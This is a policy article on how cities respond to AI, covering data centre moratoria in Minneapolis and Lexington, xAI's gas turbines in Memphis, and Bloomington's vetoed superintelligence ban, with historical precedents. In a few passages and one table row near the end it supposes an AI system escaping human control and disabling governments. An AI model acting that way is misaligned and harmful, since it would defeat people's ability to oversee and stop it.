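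Heatmap Pro, a research service, searched press reports, public records and company announcements. It found at least 25 data centre projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. Together they would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of power, roughly five times as much as Colossus 2's computers.

Both trackers show resistance growing quickly, but the dollar totals probably overstate its effect. A $10 billion project that loses two months counts as $10 billion delayed. Developers also propose more sites than they need, and some cancelled projects might have failed anyway for lack of customers or power.

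Some councils approve projects despite protests. In October 2026, the council in Hermantown, Minnesota, unanimously cleared the way for a Google data centre, although opponents had disrupted an earlier meeting with two hours of chanting. The project still faced three lawsuits, according to MPR News' *Hermantown approves controversial Google Data Center during late night meeting* (2026).

### Minneapolis: a stricter rule and a lapsed moratorium

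In 2026 Minneapolis paused most new data centres for six months, exempting downtown projects under 350,000 square feet. City staff then proposed allowing new centres only downtown, with up to 175,000 square feet of server space. The planning commission wanted a limit of 50,000 square feet and a council vote on each project. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on data center regulations* (2026) describes the compromise that a council committee approved on 9 November. The compromise set the limit at 150,000 square feet, allowed data centres only in existing downtown buildings that also had other uses, and required the larger ones to buy into a renewable energy programme.

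Most of the roughly 1,600 written comments from residents opposed data centres, and almost half called for a complete ban. Building unions wanted looser rules because their members needed work. Council member Elizabeth Shaffer argued that a few small centres in empty offices would help the tax base. She said that when downtown property loses value, the tax burden shifts to homeowners and renters.

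Attempts to add a ban or case-by-case council votes to Minneapolis's data centre ordinance failed in committee on a 6–6 tie. Three days later, with a member who had missed the committee vote present, the full council added the case-by-case votes and passed the ordinance 7–6. Aurin Chowdhury, a supporter, said the votes would let the council consider what each centre was for, including whether it would run AI surveillance, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council approves new data center limits and regulations* (2026). A refusal based on a centre's purpose would be harder to defend in court than one based on noise or power use.

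Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance on 19 November. He said he would sign the staff's original version, but that case-by-case votes would lead to "arbitrary rule making" and amount to a ban. The council tried to override him the next day but fell short of the nine votes it needed, and the moratorium expired on 21 November. MPR News' *Minneapolis will try again to pass data center regulations next month* (2026) reported that the planning commission would hold a hearing on new rules on 14 December and the council would vote on them on 17 December.

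The push for a stricter rule therefore left Minneapolis with no special rules for data centres for at least 26 days. The council could have avoided this by extending the moratorium before voting on anything contentious. Even without a rule, public pressure had already led one developer to drop its plan to buy a former newspaper printing plant beside apartment buildings.

### Lexington: a ban that missed its target

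In spring 2026, consultants working for Lexington, Kentucky, drafted rules that would ban data centres larger than 50,000 square feet throughout the surrounding county. Smaller ones would need special permission and have to be at least 1,000 feet from protected farmland, partly because noise could disturb horses, according to *The AI policy, the Pope, and the data-center ban nobody mentioned* (The Lexington Times, 2026).

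Before the rules were ready, DartPoints announced that it had bought a former Lexmark data centre in the city. "We found out when the public found out," council member Liz Sheehan told WEKU (2026). The council unanimously passed a moratorium on 9 June. It did not apply to DartPoints, because the 81,000-square-foot site already had the right zoning. Mayor Linda Gorton did, however, oppose public incentives for the project.

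The planning commission had 60 days to review the draft. In July it lowered the size limit to 40,000 square feet, capped each centre at 25 megawatts and banned evaporative cooling (Snyder, 2026, *Lexington planners add more restrictions for data centers*). It also limited noise to 30 decibels, about as loud as a whisper. Many city streets are louder than that at night, so this limit alone could rule out some sites.

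The council did not adopt this version. In October it extended the moratorium to 31 October 2027 and asked the planners to design a separate data-centre zone, according to the City of Lexington's *Data Centers in Lexington* (2026). *Lexington council advances new data center zoning rules, extends moratorium to 2027* (Czar, 2026) reports that the council also removed data centres as a main permitted use in six zoning categories. Unlike Minneapolis, Lexington kept its moratorium in place while it worked on the details. But a city that wants control over its existing data centres has to review old zoning permissions before someone buys the buildings.

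### Memphis: turbines on both sides of a state line

Local officials had been negotiating with xAI in private for months before the Memphis chamber of commerce announced the company's first Colossus data centre in June 2024. xAI said it built the site in 122 days. It brought in gas turbines to get power that quickly, and did not apply for an air permit until January 2025.

Much of the public timeline comes from *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, by the Southern Environmental Law Center, whose lawyers represent opponents of the project. In April 2025 the center photographed 35 turbines from the air. The mayor said only 15 were running, but thermal images taken later that month showed more than 30 in use. xAI removed the unpermitted turbines after the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, threatened to sue. The county health department then approved a permit for 15.

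Two weeks later, an xAI affiliate bought a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Colossus 2. By April 2026 the company had installed at least 27 turbines there, according to a lawsuit the NAACP filed that month. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) cites later court filings that put the number at 57. Memphis could not regulate the plant, even though it powers a data centre in the city. This resembles leakage, though xAI may also have wanted the site because it was close and suited to generating power.

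Mississippi's environmental regulator had told xAI that the gas turbines did not need permits because they were on trailers and would stay for less than a year. The US Justice Department and the state's governor asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit over the turbines. On 30 October 2026 a federal judge let the lawsuit continue and ruled that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources" (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The company could face penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, but the turbines have already supplied power for more than a year.

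In August 2025, the Memphis city council voted to reserve a quarter of the tax revenue from xAI for the neighbourhoods closest to the company's sites. The city could have had more bargaining power if it had negotiated that share, and a limit on turbines, before xAI started building.

### Jobs, taxes and household bills

*Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), by the state legislature's audit office, JLARC, is the most thorough independent study of local costs and benefits. Virginia has more data centres than anywhere else in the world. JLARC found that building a typical 250,000-square-foot centre employs about 1,500 people at its peak, but running it takes only about 50. A data centre would therefore replace few of the jobs in an office district that has lost thousands, though it may be better than an empty building.

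Tax revenue can be a much larger benefit. JLARC examined Virginia localities with established data-centre industries and found that the centres provided between less than 1% and 31% of local revenue. Much of this comes from taxes on computers, which lose value quickly. If a county got 31% of its revenue from data centres and their taxable value fell by a fifth, it would lose about 6% of its total revenue. A county that relies on AI companies for revenue would also be exposed to a fall in AI investment, so it would be safer to put the money into reserves and one-off projects than into permanent commitments.

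Tax abatements can cost a city much of the benefit. Suppose a data centre with 50 permanent jobs would owe $10 million a year in property tax, and the city waives 75% of it. The city collects $2.5 million and gives up $7.5 million, or $150,000 a year per job. Counting only this tax, the city gains on average if there is more than a 75% chance that the company would have gone elsewhere without the abatement.

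The economist Timothy Bartik estimated in 2018 that typical American incentives change between 2% and 25% of companies' decisions about where to locate. Data centres may be an exception, since their owners can put expensive equipment in many states. Virginia's legislative audit commission, JLARC, estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment that received the state's sales-tax exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. States therefore have a reason to agree not to outbid one another, but a city that refuses to offer incentives on its own could lose a project. Good Jobs First, a group critical of corporate subsidies, reported in 2025 that at least ten states were each losing more than $100 million a year in tax revenue to data-centre exemptions.

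The effect of data centres on electricity bills depends on whether the grid has spare capacity. A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that American states where electricity demand had grown in recent years tended to have smaller price rises, because more customers shared the fixed costs of the grid. But when demand outgrows supply, everyone may pay for new power stations and lines. The independent monitor of PJM, the grid that serves Virginia and all or part of 12 other states, attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of securing power for 2025–26 to data centres. JLARC projected that growing demand could add $14 to $37 to a typical Virginia household's monthly bill by 2040, before inflation.

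Most data centres in JLARC's study used no more water than a large office building, although a few used far more. Cooling systems that evaporate less water often need more electricity, so Lexington's proposed ban on evaporative cooling could save water but raise power use. A city should ask for estimates of both water and electricity use before choosing.

Gas turbines can also worsen air quality. Oil & Gas Watch's *Natural gas power grab for Musk AI data center in Memphis* reports that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near Colossus rose by about 79%, based on satellite data that University of Tennessee researchers analysed at TIME magazine's request. SELC cites TIME's reporting for a rise of just 3% in average levels, which suggests that the increase came mainly from short episodes of heavy pollution. A before-and-after comparison like this can't fully separate the effect of the turbines from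 the effects of traffic, industry and weather.

### Whether refusals slow AI development

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Suppose total AI computing capacity grows at that rate, local refusals block 5% of all new capacity, and none of it is built elsewhere. The world would then have 95% of the capacity it would otherwise have had. Growth would make up the difference in ln(1/0.95) divided by ln 2.5, which is 0.056 years, or about 20 days. If communities kept blocking 5% every year, the delay would stay at about 20 days.

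The table also shows what would happen if three-quarters of the blocked capacity moved to other sites.

| Share of new capacity blocked | Delay if none relocates | Delay if three-quarters relocates |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 days | 5 days |
| 25% | 115 days | 26 days |
| 50% | 276 days | 53 days |

These figures measure computing capacity, which is only one influence on AI progress. Developers also improve their methods, and a company short of chips could protect its most important training runs by cutting back on other work. A refusal could hurt one company more than the average suggests if it blocked a very large site the company was counting on.

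Developers often seem to respond to a local refusal by building under another government's rules. In August 2025, Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex land for a large data centre. The developer kept the same site under county rules and redesigned the centre to use much less water. Singapore, which has the powers of a national government, paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022. Developers then built heavily across the border in Johor, Malaysia, though cheaper land and electricity would probably have attracted some of them anyway. In both cases, the decision's effect on where or how companies built is clearer than its effect on how much they built.

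Refusals also matter less when chips are scarce, because a company that loses one site can send its chips to another. Many refusals at once could have a larger effect if sites with enough electricity were scarcer than chips, especially if they covered most places with spare power. Companies might then have to wait years for new power lines or pay for their own generators. If this slowed yearly growth in capacity from 2.5-fold to twofold, a tenfold increase would take 3.3 years instead of 2.5. The delay would keep lengthening while growth stayed slower, unlike the fixed delays in the table.

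If local refusals of data centres became widespread, national governments would probably intervene. In 2022 councillors in South Dublin voted for a county development plan that banned new data centres, and the Irish government ordered them to reverse the ban.

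## Whether local action can reduce risks from the most advanced AI

Refusing data centres would probably delay AI development by only days or weeks. Some councils are therefore looking for other ways to reduce large-scale risks from the most capable AI systems, such as loss of human control or help with mass-casualty weapons. In November 2026, Bloomington, Indiana, tried to ban artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any person.

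### From a resolution to a ban in Bloomington

In 2023, council member Dave Rollo of Bloomington, Indiana, first proposed a resolution on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. It called for a moratorium on developing AGI until someone could guarantee that it was aligned with human values. Although the resolution was nonbinding, Indiana University objected a few hours before the council meeting, citing possible effects on its technology research funding, according to The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington resolution on hazards of general AI withdrawn*. Council member Steve Volan doubted that the resolution would influence the state when its flagship university opposed it. Few members disputed that AI could be dangerous, but Rollo did not have the votes and withdrew the proposal after an hour of debate.

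He tried again in 2026, after contacting the university's computing school, and the council passed a new version 9–0 on 10 June. Bloomington Common Council's *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) urges Congress to halt AGI development unless it is guaranteed to pose no extinction risk, and to seek international agreements on the same terms. Nobody can give such a guarantee, so taken literally, the resolution calls for an indefinite ban. It also asks other local governments to help raise awareness. It gives instructions only to the city clerk, who had to send copies to state and federal leaders.

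Isak Asare, the council president who signed the resolution, co-wrote Stockton's 2019 AI strategy. When he was running for a seat in 2023, Bloomington's council had not discussed writing a similar plan.

Rollo then sponsored Ordinance 2026-29, which would ban distributing or deploying superintelligence within the city. The council passed it 7–0 on 4 November, with two members absent. *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (Sandweiss, 2026) reports that it covers technology that can improve itself autonomously and is capable of "vastly outperforming any human". *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (WBIW, 2026) describes the ban as a temporary measure while there is no state or federal law. The city could impose civil penalties or refer violations to the county prosecutor. Before the final vote, the council narrowed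 the ordinance, partly to address concerns that it could affect people who use ordinary AI tools.

A federal bill uses a much broader definition. Senator Bernie Sanders announced the bill on 3 September, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The best AI systems at the end of 2026 arguably qualify. Bloomington's definition excludes today's products, so the city would have nothing to enforce until developers built something much more capable.

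### The mayor's veto

Mayor Kerry Thomson had approved the June resolution, but on 19 November she refused to sign the ordinance. In a statement carried by WBIW's *Mayor Kerry Thomson declines to sign Artificial Superintelligence Ordinance 2026-29* (2026), she questioned how the city would identify violations, what authority it had over them and what enforcement would involve. She also worried that the ordinance might discourage researchers and investors.

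Enforcement would be difficult at every stage. Suppose a company in another state offered a superintelligent system online and a Bloomington accountant used it. To find out, the city might have to monitor what residents do on their computers. It would then have to prove that the system met the definition of superintelligence, probably using internal records it could not force the developer to hand over. A court might also have to decide whether the company had deployed the system in Bloomington or in the state where its servers were. Indiana generally caps fines for breaking a local ordinance at $2,500 for a first violation and $7,500 for later ones, which would hardly deter a large AI company.

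Thomson called the possible need to monitor private digital activity "especially troubling" because the city had recently strengthened protections against government surveillance. She was probably referring to the ban on automatic licence-plate readers that the council had passed in October (Askins, 2026, *Bloomington council votes 7–0 to ban license plate readers*). The city could avoid such monitoring by acting only on public announcements and complaints, but it would then miss anyone who used a banned system quietly.

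Rollo answered the economic objection by saying that superintelligence is "emphatically not" what local companies or the university use. Askins (2026) points out in *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns* that investors might still worry about how the city would interpret a ban with no settled technical boundaries.

The council had a chance to override the veto on 2 December, which required six of its nine votes, one fewer than the ordinance had received. There is no clear public record yet of whether it tried. After the veto, Rollo said he was optimistic about agreeing on a revised version with the mayor, so he may have preferred to negotiate.

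### Why a city might make no difference

No leading AI developer is based in Bloomington. The companies that could build superintelligence do most of their research in a few large cities and train their models in data centres in several states and countries. Bloomington has no authority over that work. Even San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, has none under California's SB 53.

A ban that covers one city is also easy to avoid, so it would mostly change where people used the prohibited system. A company could run the system from an office in the next town, and a resident could connect to it while travelling.

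Few city halls employ anyone who can judge whether an AI model is dangerous. None of the 18 footnotes in Bloomington's June resolution cites a peer-reviewed study, and most cite news articles, open letters or advocacy groups' web pages. Such sources are enough for a statement of concern, but inspecting a model would require technical tests that national bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute are still developing.

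Rollo believes superintelligence is a deadly risk to everyone, but even a perfectly enforced ban in Bloomington, a city of about 80,000 people, would give residents very little protection. A disease that someone designed with AI in another country could still reach them, and an AI system that escaped human control would not stop at the city limits.

### How a city might still have influence

Rollo's supporters hope other cities and higher governments will copy the ordinance, which they do not expect to stop superintelligence by itself. Several hundred local laws could show members of Congress that their voters care about the subject, and companies facing many different local rules might ask for one national law.

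A resolution costs so little that even a tiny chance of success could justify it. Suppose a national law would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people by one percentage point, saving 10,000 lives on average. If a council's resolution raised the chance of that law passing by one in a million, it would save a hundredth of a life on average. American transport officials value a life at roughly $13 million, so this would be worth about $130,000, far more than an evening of a council's time. But the chances in this example are invented, and the true effect could be zero. It could even be negative if the resolution made the cause look foolish, or if an ordinance provoked the state to override more useful local AI rules.

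Cities with AI laboratories could have more direct influence. Their officials approve buildings, meet company leaders and represent many of the employees. These cities also have the most to lose if a company leaves.

A city can also prepare for the consequences of an AI disaster, whatever its cause. It doesn't need authority over AI developers to keep a water plant running by hand. This is an argument for preparing for a disaster that a city probably can't prevent, so it supports a different kind of local action from Bloomington's ban.

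Local governments have tried to influence other dangerous technologies and industries, and their record gives some idea of when the first two of these hopes are realistic.

### Cambridge's pause on gene research

In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory for experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Some scientists feared that an altered microbe could escape and cause disease. Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings. In July the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to pause the riskier experiments for three months, and it later extended the pause.

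Cambridge appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, an engineer and a former councillor. They spent about four months questioning scientists on both sides of the debate over recombinant DNA research, then unanimously recommended that it continue with extra safeguards. In February 1977 the council passed the first local law on recombinant DNA in the United States. Federal safety guidelines bound only laboratories with federal money, but Cambridge made every laboratory in the city follow them, added some requirements of its own and set up a local biohazards committee.

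Other university towns, including Princeton, Amherst and Berkeley, soon adopted rules, as did the states of Maryland and New York. Congress considered several national bills in the late 1970s but passed none.

The pause also pushed some research elsewhere. Tom Maniatis, a young Harvard biologist, moved to the California Institute of Technology, partly because of the dispute, and helped build one of the first libraries of human genes there. But biotechnology companies still came to Cambridge. The city extended its rules to commercial production in 1981, and Biogen, an early biotechnology company, opened there the following year. The area around MIT is now one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology. Harvard and MIT were probably the main attraction, but company founders also valued knowing what the city would allow.

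In Cambridge, a university, a council and worried residents settled a dispute over a new science that few of them understood, which is encouraging for Bloomington. The case also suggests that whether Thomson's economic concern applies depends on the kind of rule. Cambridge's laboratories received a list of conditions they could meet, while Bloomington's ordinance offers developers no way to show that a system is safe.

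Cambridge had important advantages, however. The laboratories were inside the city, the research needed special rooms that an inspector could visit, and an escape would have harmed neighbours first. The council could also use detailed federal guidelines instead of writing its own. An AI researcher can work from any office while the model runs hundreds of miles away, and cities have no equivalent federal safety rules to apply.

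It is also unclear how much harm the Cambridge ordinance prevented. Federal officials began relaxing their guidelines in 1978 as evidence grew that most experiments were safer than people had feared. Places without local laws did not suffer the outbreaks that worried Vellucci. The ordinance's clearest benefit was that residents and scientists could both accept the result.

### Nuclear-free zones and the freeze campaign

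In the 1980s, more than a hundred American local governments and many British councils declared themselves nuclear-free zones. Some only stated their opposition to nuclear weapons, while others tried to ban work on them.

In 1988, voters in Oakland, California, approved an act that prohibited nuclear weapons work in the city, restricted the transport of radioactive materials and limited the city's dealings with weapons companies. The federal government sued, and in 1990 a judge struck down the act because it interfered with national control over defence and nuclear materials. In 1992 Oakland passed a narrower ordinance that relied more on the city's own contracts and investments. A court could strike down a city's ban on superintelligence for similar reasons if Congress passed a law on advanced AI or if the military used the banned system.

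Nuclear-free zones were easiest to pass in places that had no weapons work to lose. In 1983, about 60% of voters in Cambridge rejected a ban that would have affected Draper Laboratory, a large local employer that designed guidance systems for nuclear missiles. Local AI regulation could meet the same resistance. A council in a city with a major AI laboratory would have more to regulate than Bloomington has, but local workers, suppliers and the city's budget would also depend on the company.

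Resolutions had somewhat more influence than bans. In March 1982, more than 150 town meetings in Vermont supported a freeze on nuclear weapons by the United States and the Soviet Union. Hundreds of city councils and several state legislatures passed similar resolutions, and in May 1983 the House of Representatives voted 278 to 149 for a non-binding version. The freeze never became national policy. Some historians believe the campaign pushed President Reagan towards arms talks, but local votes were one part of a movement that also included huge demonstrations, churches and scientists.

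That is the closest precedent for Bloomington's June resolution, because the councils asked the national government to use powers that the councils themselves lacked. But the freeze campaign made a simple demand that both superpowers could understand, and they could largely check compliance by satellite. A pause on AGI would require governments to agree on what counts as AGI and to monitor private companies as well as one another. The freeze campaign also grew very quickly, while no other city appears to have copied Bloomington's ban by early December. A month is too short to conclude much from that, especially while the ordinance's future is uncertain.

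In Britain, councils gained influence by refusing to cooperate. The government called off a national civil-defence exercise in 1982 after more than a third of county councils declined to take part. It then issued regulations requiring them to plan for war. The councils therefore gained a short delay, but lost some of their freedom and missed a chance to practise for an emergency.

### How smoking bans spread

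The best evidence on how local laws spread comes from American smoking restrictions, because hundreds of cities adopted them over several decades. *Bottom-Up Federalism* (Shipan and Volden, 2006) covers the years 1975 to 2000 and finds that city restrictions made a state more likely to pass its own if its legislature was well staffed and met for much of the year, or if its health groups were strong. In other states, city restrictions made a state law less likely.

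Shipan and Volden compare the second effect to a pressure valve. Once the towns that cared most had their own smoking bans, their residents had less reason to press for a statewide ban. Legislators could also say that cities were already handling the problem. These are statistical associations, and attitudes to smoking were changing at the same time, but the study accounted for several political and economic differences between states.

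*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008) studied 675 of the largest American cities. Cities were more likely to restrict smoking if many others in their state had already done so, and for a short time they also copied larger neighbours. They were less likely to restrict smoking in restaurants if customers could easily go to another town. A few early cities can therefore influence others, but cities may hesitate to adopt rules that people can avoid by going elsewhere.

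The tobacco industry responded by lobbying for weak state laws that overrode stronger local ones. At the end of 2004, 19 states pre-empted local smoking rules in workplaces, restaurants or government buildings, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. After several repeals, 12 still did at the end of 2009. AI companies and their allies could do the same, and the Texas ban on local AI rules shows that a state can block such rules long before many cities have passed any.

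Bloomington has some experience of this process, having restricted smoking in most workplaces in 2003, nine years before Indiana passed a weaker statewide law. But a smoking ban clears the air in local restaurants even if no other city adopts one, and other councils can visit, talk to the owners and look for changes in hospital admissions. A superintelligence ban would produce no visible local benefit that other councils could learn from, because the technology does not exist yet and the danger does not depend on where people use it.

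That difference also makes local action less likely to reduce pressure for federal action. A resident who fears human extinction has no reason to stop lobbying Congress just because Bloomington has passed an ordinance. State pre-emption is probably the greater danger for Bloomington, whose state legislature has already stopped it from restricting plastic bags.

### Mayors acting together

A group of cities can offer an AI company more than a single city can, including a larger market and more publicity. But the Mayors AI Forum, founded in April 2026, is too new to judge by its results, and there appears to be no public account of it changing how a company trains, tests or releases a model.

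Strong Cities Network, an association of local governments that began by working against extremism, has focused on informing officials. Briefings like the one it held in July 2026 can help a city that has no AI specialist. But it is unclear whether officials changed anything afterwards, because there seems to be no follow-up study of how many bought backups, rehearsed an outage or altered a contract.

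Large networks of cities can still fail to change what national governments do. Mayors for Peace, which the mayor of Hiroshima started in 1982, has more than 8,000 member cities. It campaigned to eliminate nuclear weapons by 2020, but the countries that had them kept them. The campaign may have helped build support for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed country has joined. Superpowers had strong reasons to ignore the mayors, and AI companies racing one another may have similar reasons to ignore cities.

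City groups have had more success defending their own powers. Associations of American cities and counties opposed the ten-year ban on state and local AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025. Governors, state attorneys general and children's groups also opposed it, so the associations can't claim most of the credit. The vote shows that Congress can respond when local governments join a broad coalition with one clear demand. But this coalition wanted to keep existing powers, which is easier to win than new limits on AI developers.

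Bloomington's effect on Congress is even harder to find. The council sent its June resolution to Indiana's congressional delegation, but the federal bill to ban superintelligence came from Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas. They announced it two months before Bloomington passed its ban, so the ordinance can't have inspired it. Thomson credited the ordinance with advancing the national conversation, but the ridicule it attracted may have discouraged some other councils.

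The mayors' groups could make their influence easier to measure by making specific requests. For example, they could ask developers to warn cities before withdrawing a model that emergency services use, to tell affected cities about serious security incidents within 24 hours, and to keep a contact available at night. Anyone could then check which companies had agreed and whether they kept their promises. These commitments would do little to prevent a catastrophe, but they would help cities respond to one, and companies could make them without slowing their research.

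### Preventing a catastrophe and limiting local damage

The precedents support modest hopes that local action can help prevent harm from advanced AI. A resolution is cheap, is legal in most places, and may add a little to a larger campaign. A local ban attracts more publicity but also brings legal costs and a greater risk of pre-emption. Neither gives a city direct control over a developer in another state.

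Biological risks are a partial exception. An AI model might help someone design a dangerous virus, but the person would also need materials, equipment and somewhere to work. Cambridge still requires laboratories that work with recombinant DNA to hold permits. A city with many biology laboratories could use similar rules to check who has access to them. This would also protect people outside the city, although someone planning an attack could look for a laboratory elsewhere.

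There is much stronger evidence that cities can limit damage from a disaster they did not cause. In 1918 American cities could not stop influenza from arriving, but they could choose how soon to close schools, theatres and churches. Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch (2007) compared 17 cities and found that peak death rates were about half as high in cities that introduced several measures early as in cities that did not. Philadelphia held a large parade after influenza had reached the city, and its weekly death rate peaked at 257 per 100,000 people. St. Louis introduced restrictions within days of its first civilian cases, and its weekly rate peaked at 31 per 100,000.

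The difference in total deaths was smaller, about 20%, and less certain, partly because the disease often returned when cities lifted their restrictions. The cities also differed in other ways, such as when the epidemic arrived. The study still suggests that a local health officer with authority to act quickly could save lives in an epidemic, including one that began with AI-assisted research. A pathogen designed to spread undetected could leave that officer much less time to act.

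The table applies the same distinction to three kinds of disaster. Its judgements are based on the precedents above and on past outages and attacks, because no city has experienced an AI catastrophe.

| Disaster | What a city could do to prevent it | What a city could do to limit the damage | What would remain beyond its control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attack on water, power or emergency calls | Secure the systems it owns | Run them by hand and use fallback services | A long failure of the national grid or phone network |
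| Epidemic caused by an engineered pathogen | Check access to local laboratories | Test wastewater, store masks and close crowded places early | Developing vaccines and controlling borders |
| AI system that escapes human control | Almost nothing beyond lobbying | Disconnect city systems and keep essential services going | Stopping the system itself |

Local preparation helps most when a disaster is serious but help eventually arrives. If an attack stopped a region's water pumps for two weeks, a city with manual controls and stored water could prevent many deaths. If the outage lasted a year, the city would run short of fuel, medicines and spare parts it cannot make.

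Preparation would do almost nothing against the worst outcome that Rollo fears. Paper records and spare radios would not protect residents from an AI system that had disabled national governments and no longer depended on people. Someone who thinks this outcome is likely has good reason to put most of their effort into national and international rules, and to value a council mainly because it can also call for them. Spending additional money on the water plant makes more sense for someone who expects smaller disasters first.

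A council pursuing these aims has to divide its time more than its money, since a resolution costs little. Bloomington could keep asking Congress for a moratorium while its departments plan how to operate through two weeks without power, phones and AI services. It could also follow Cambridge's example by asking a board of residents and university researchers to propose conditions for the AI that the city buys. None of this would require the city to monitor private computers, and the mayor's staff would have the authority to carry it out.
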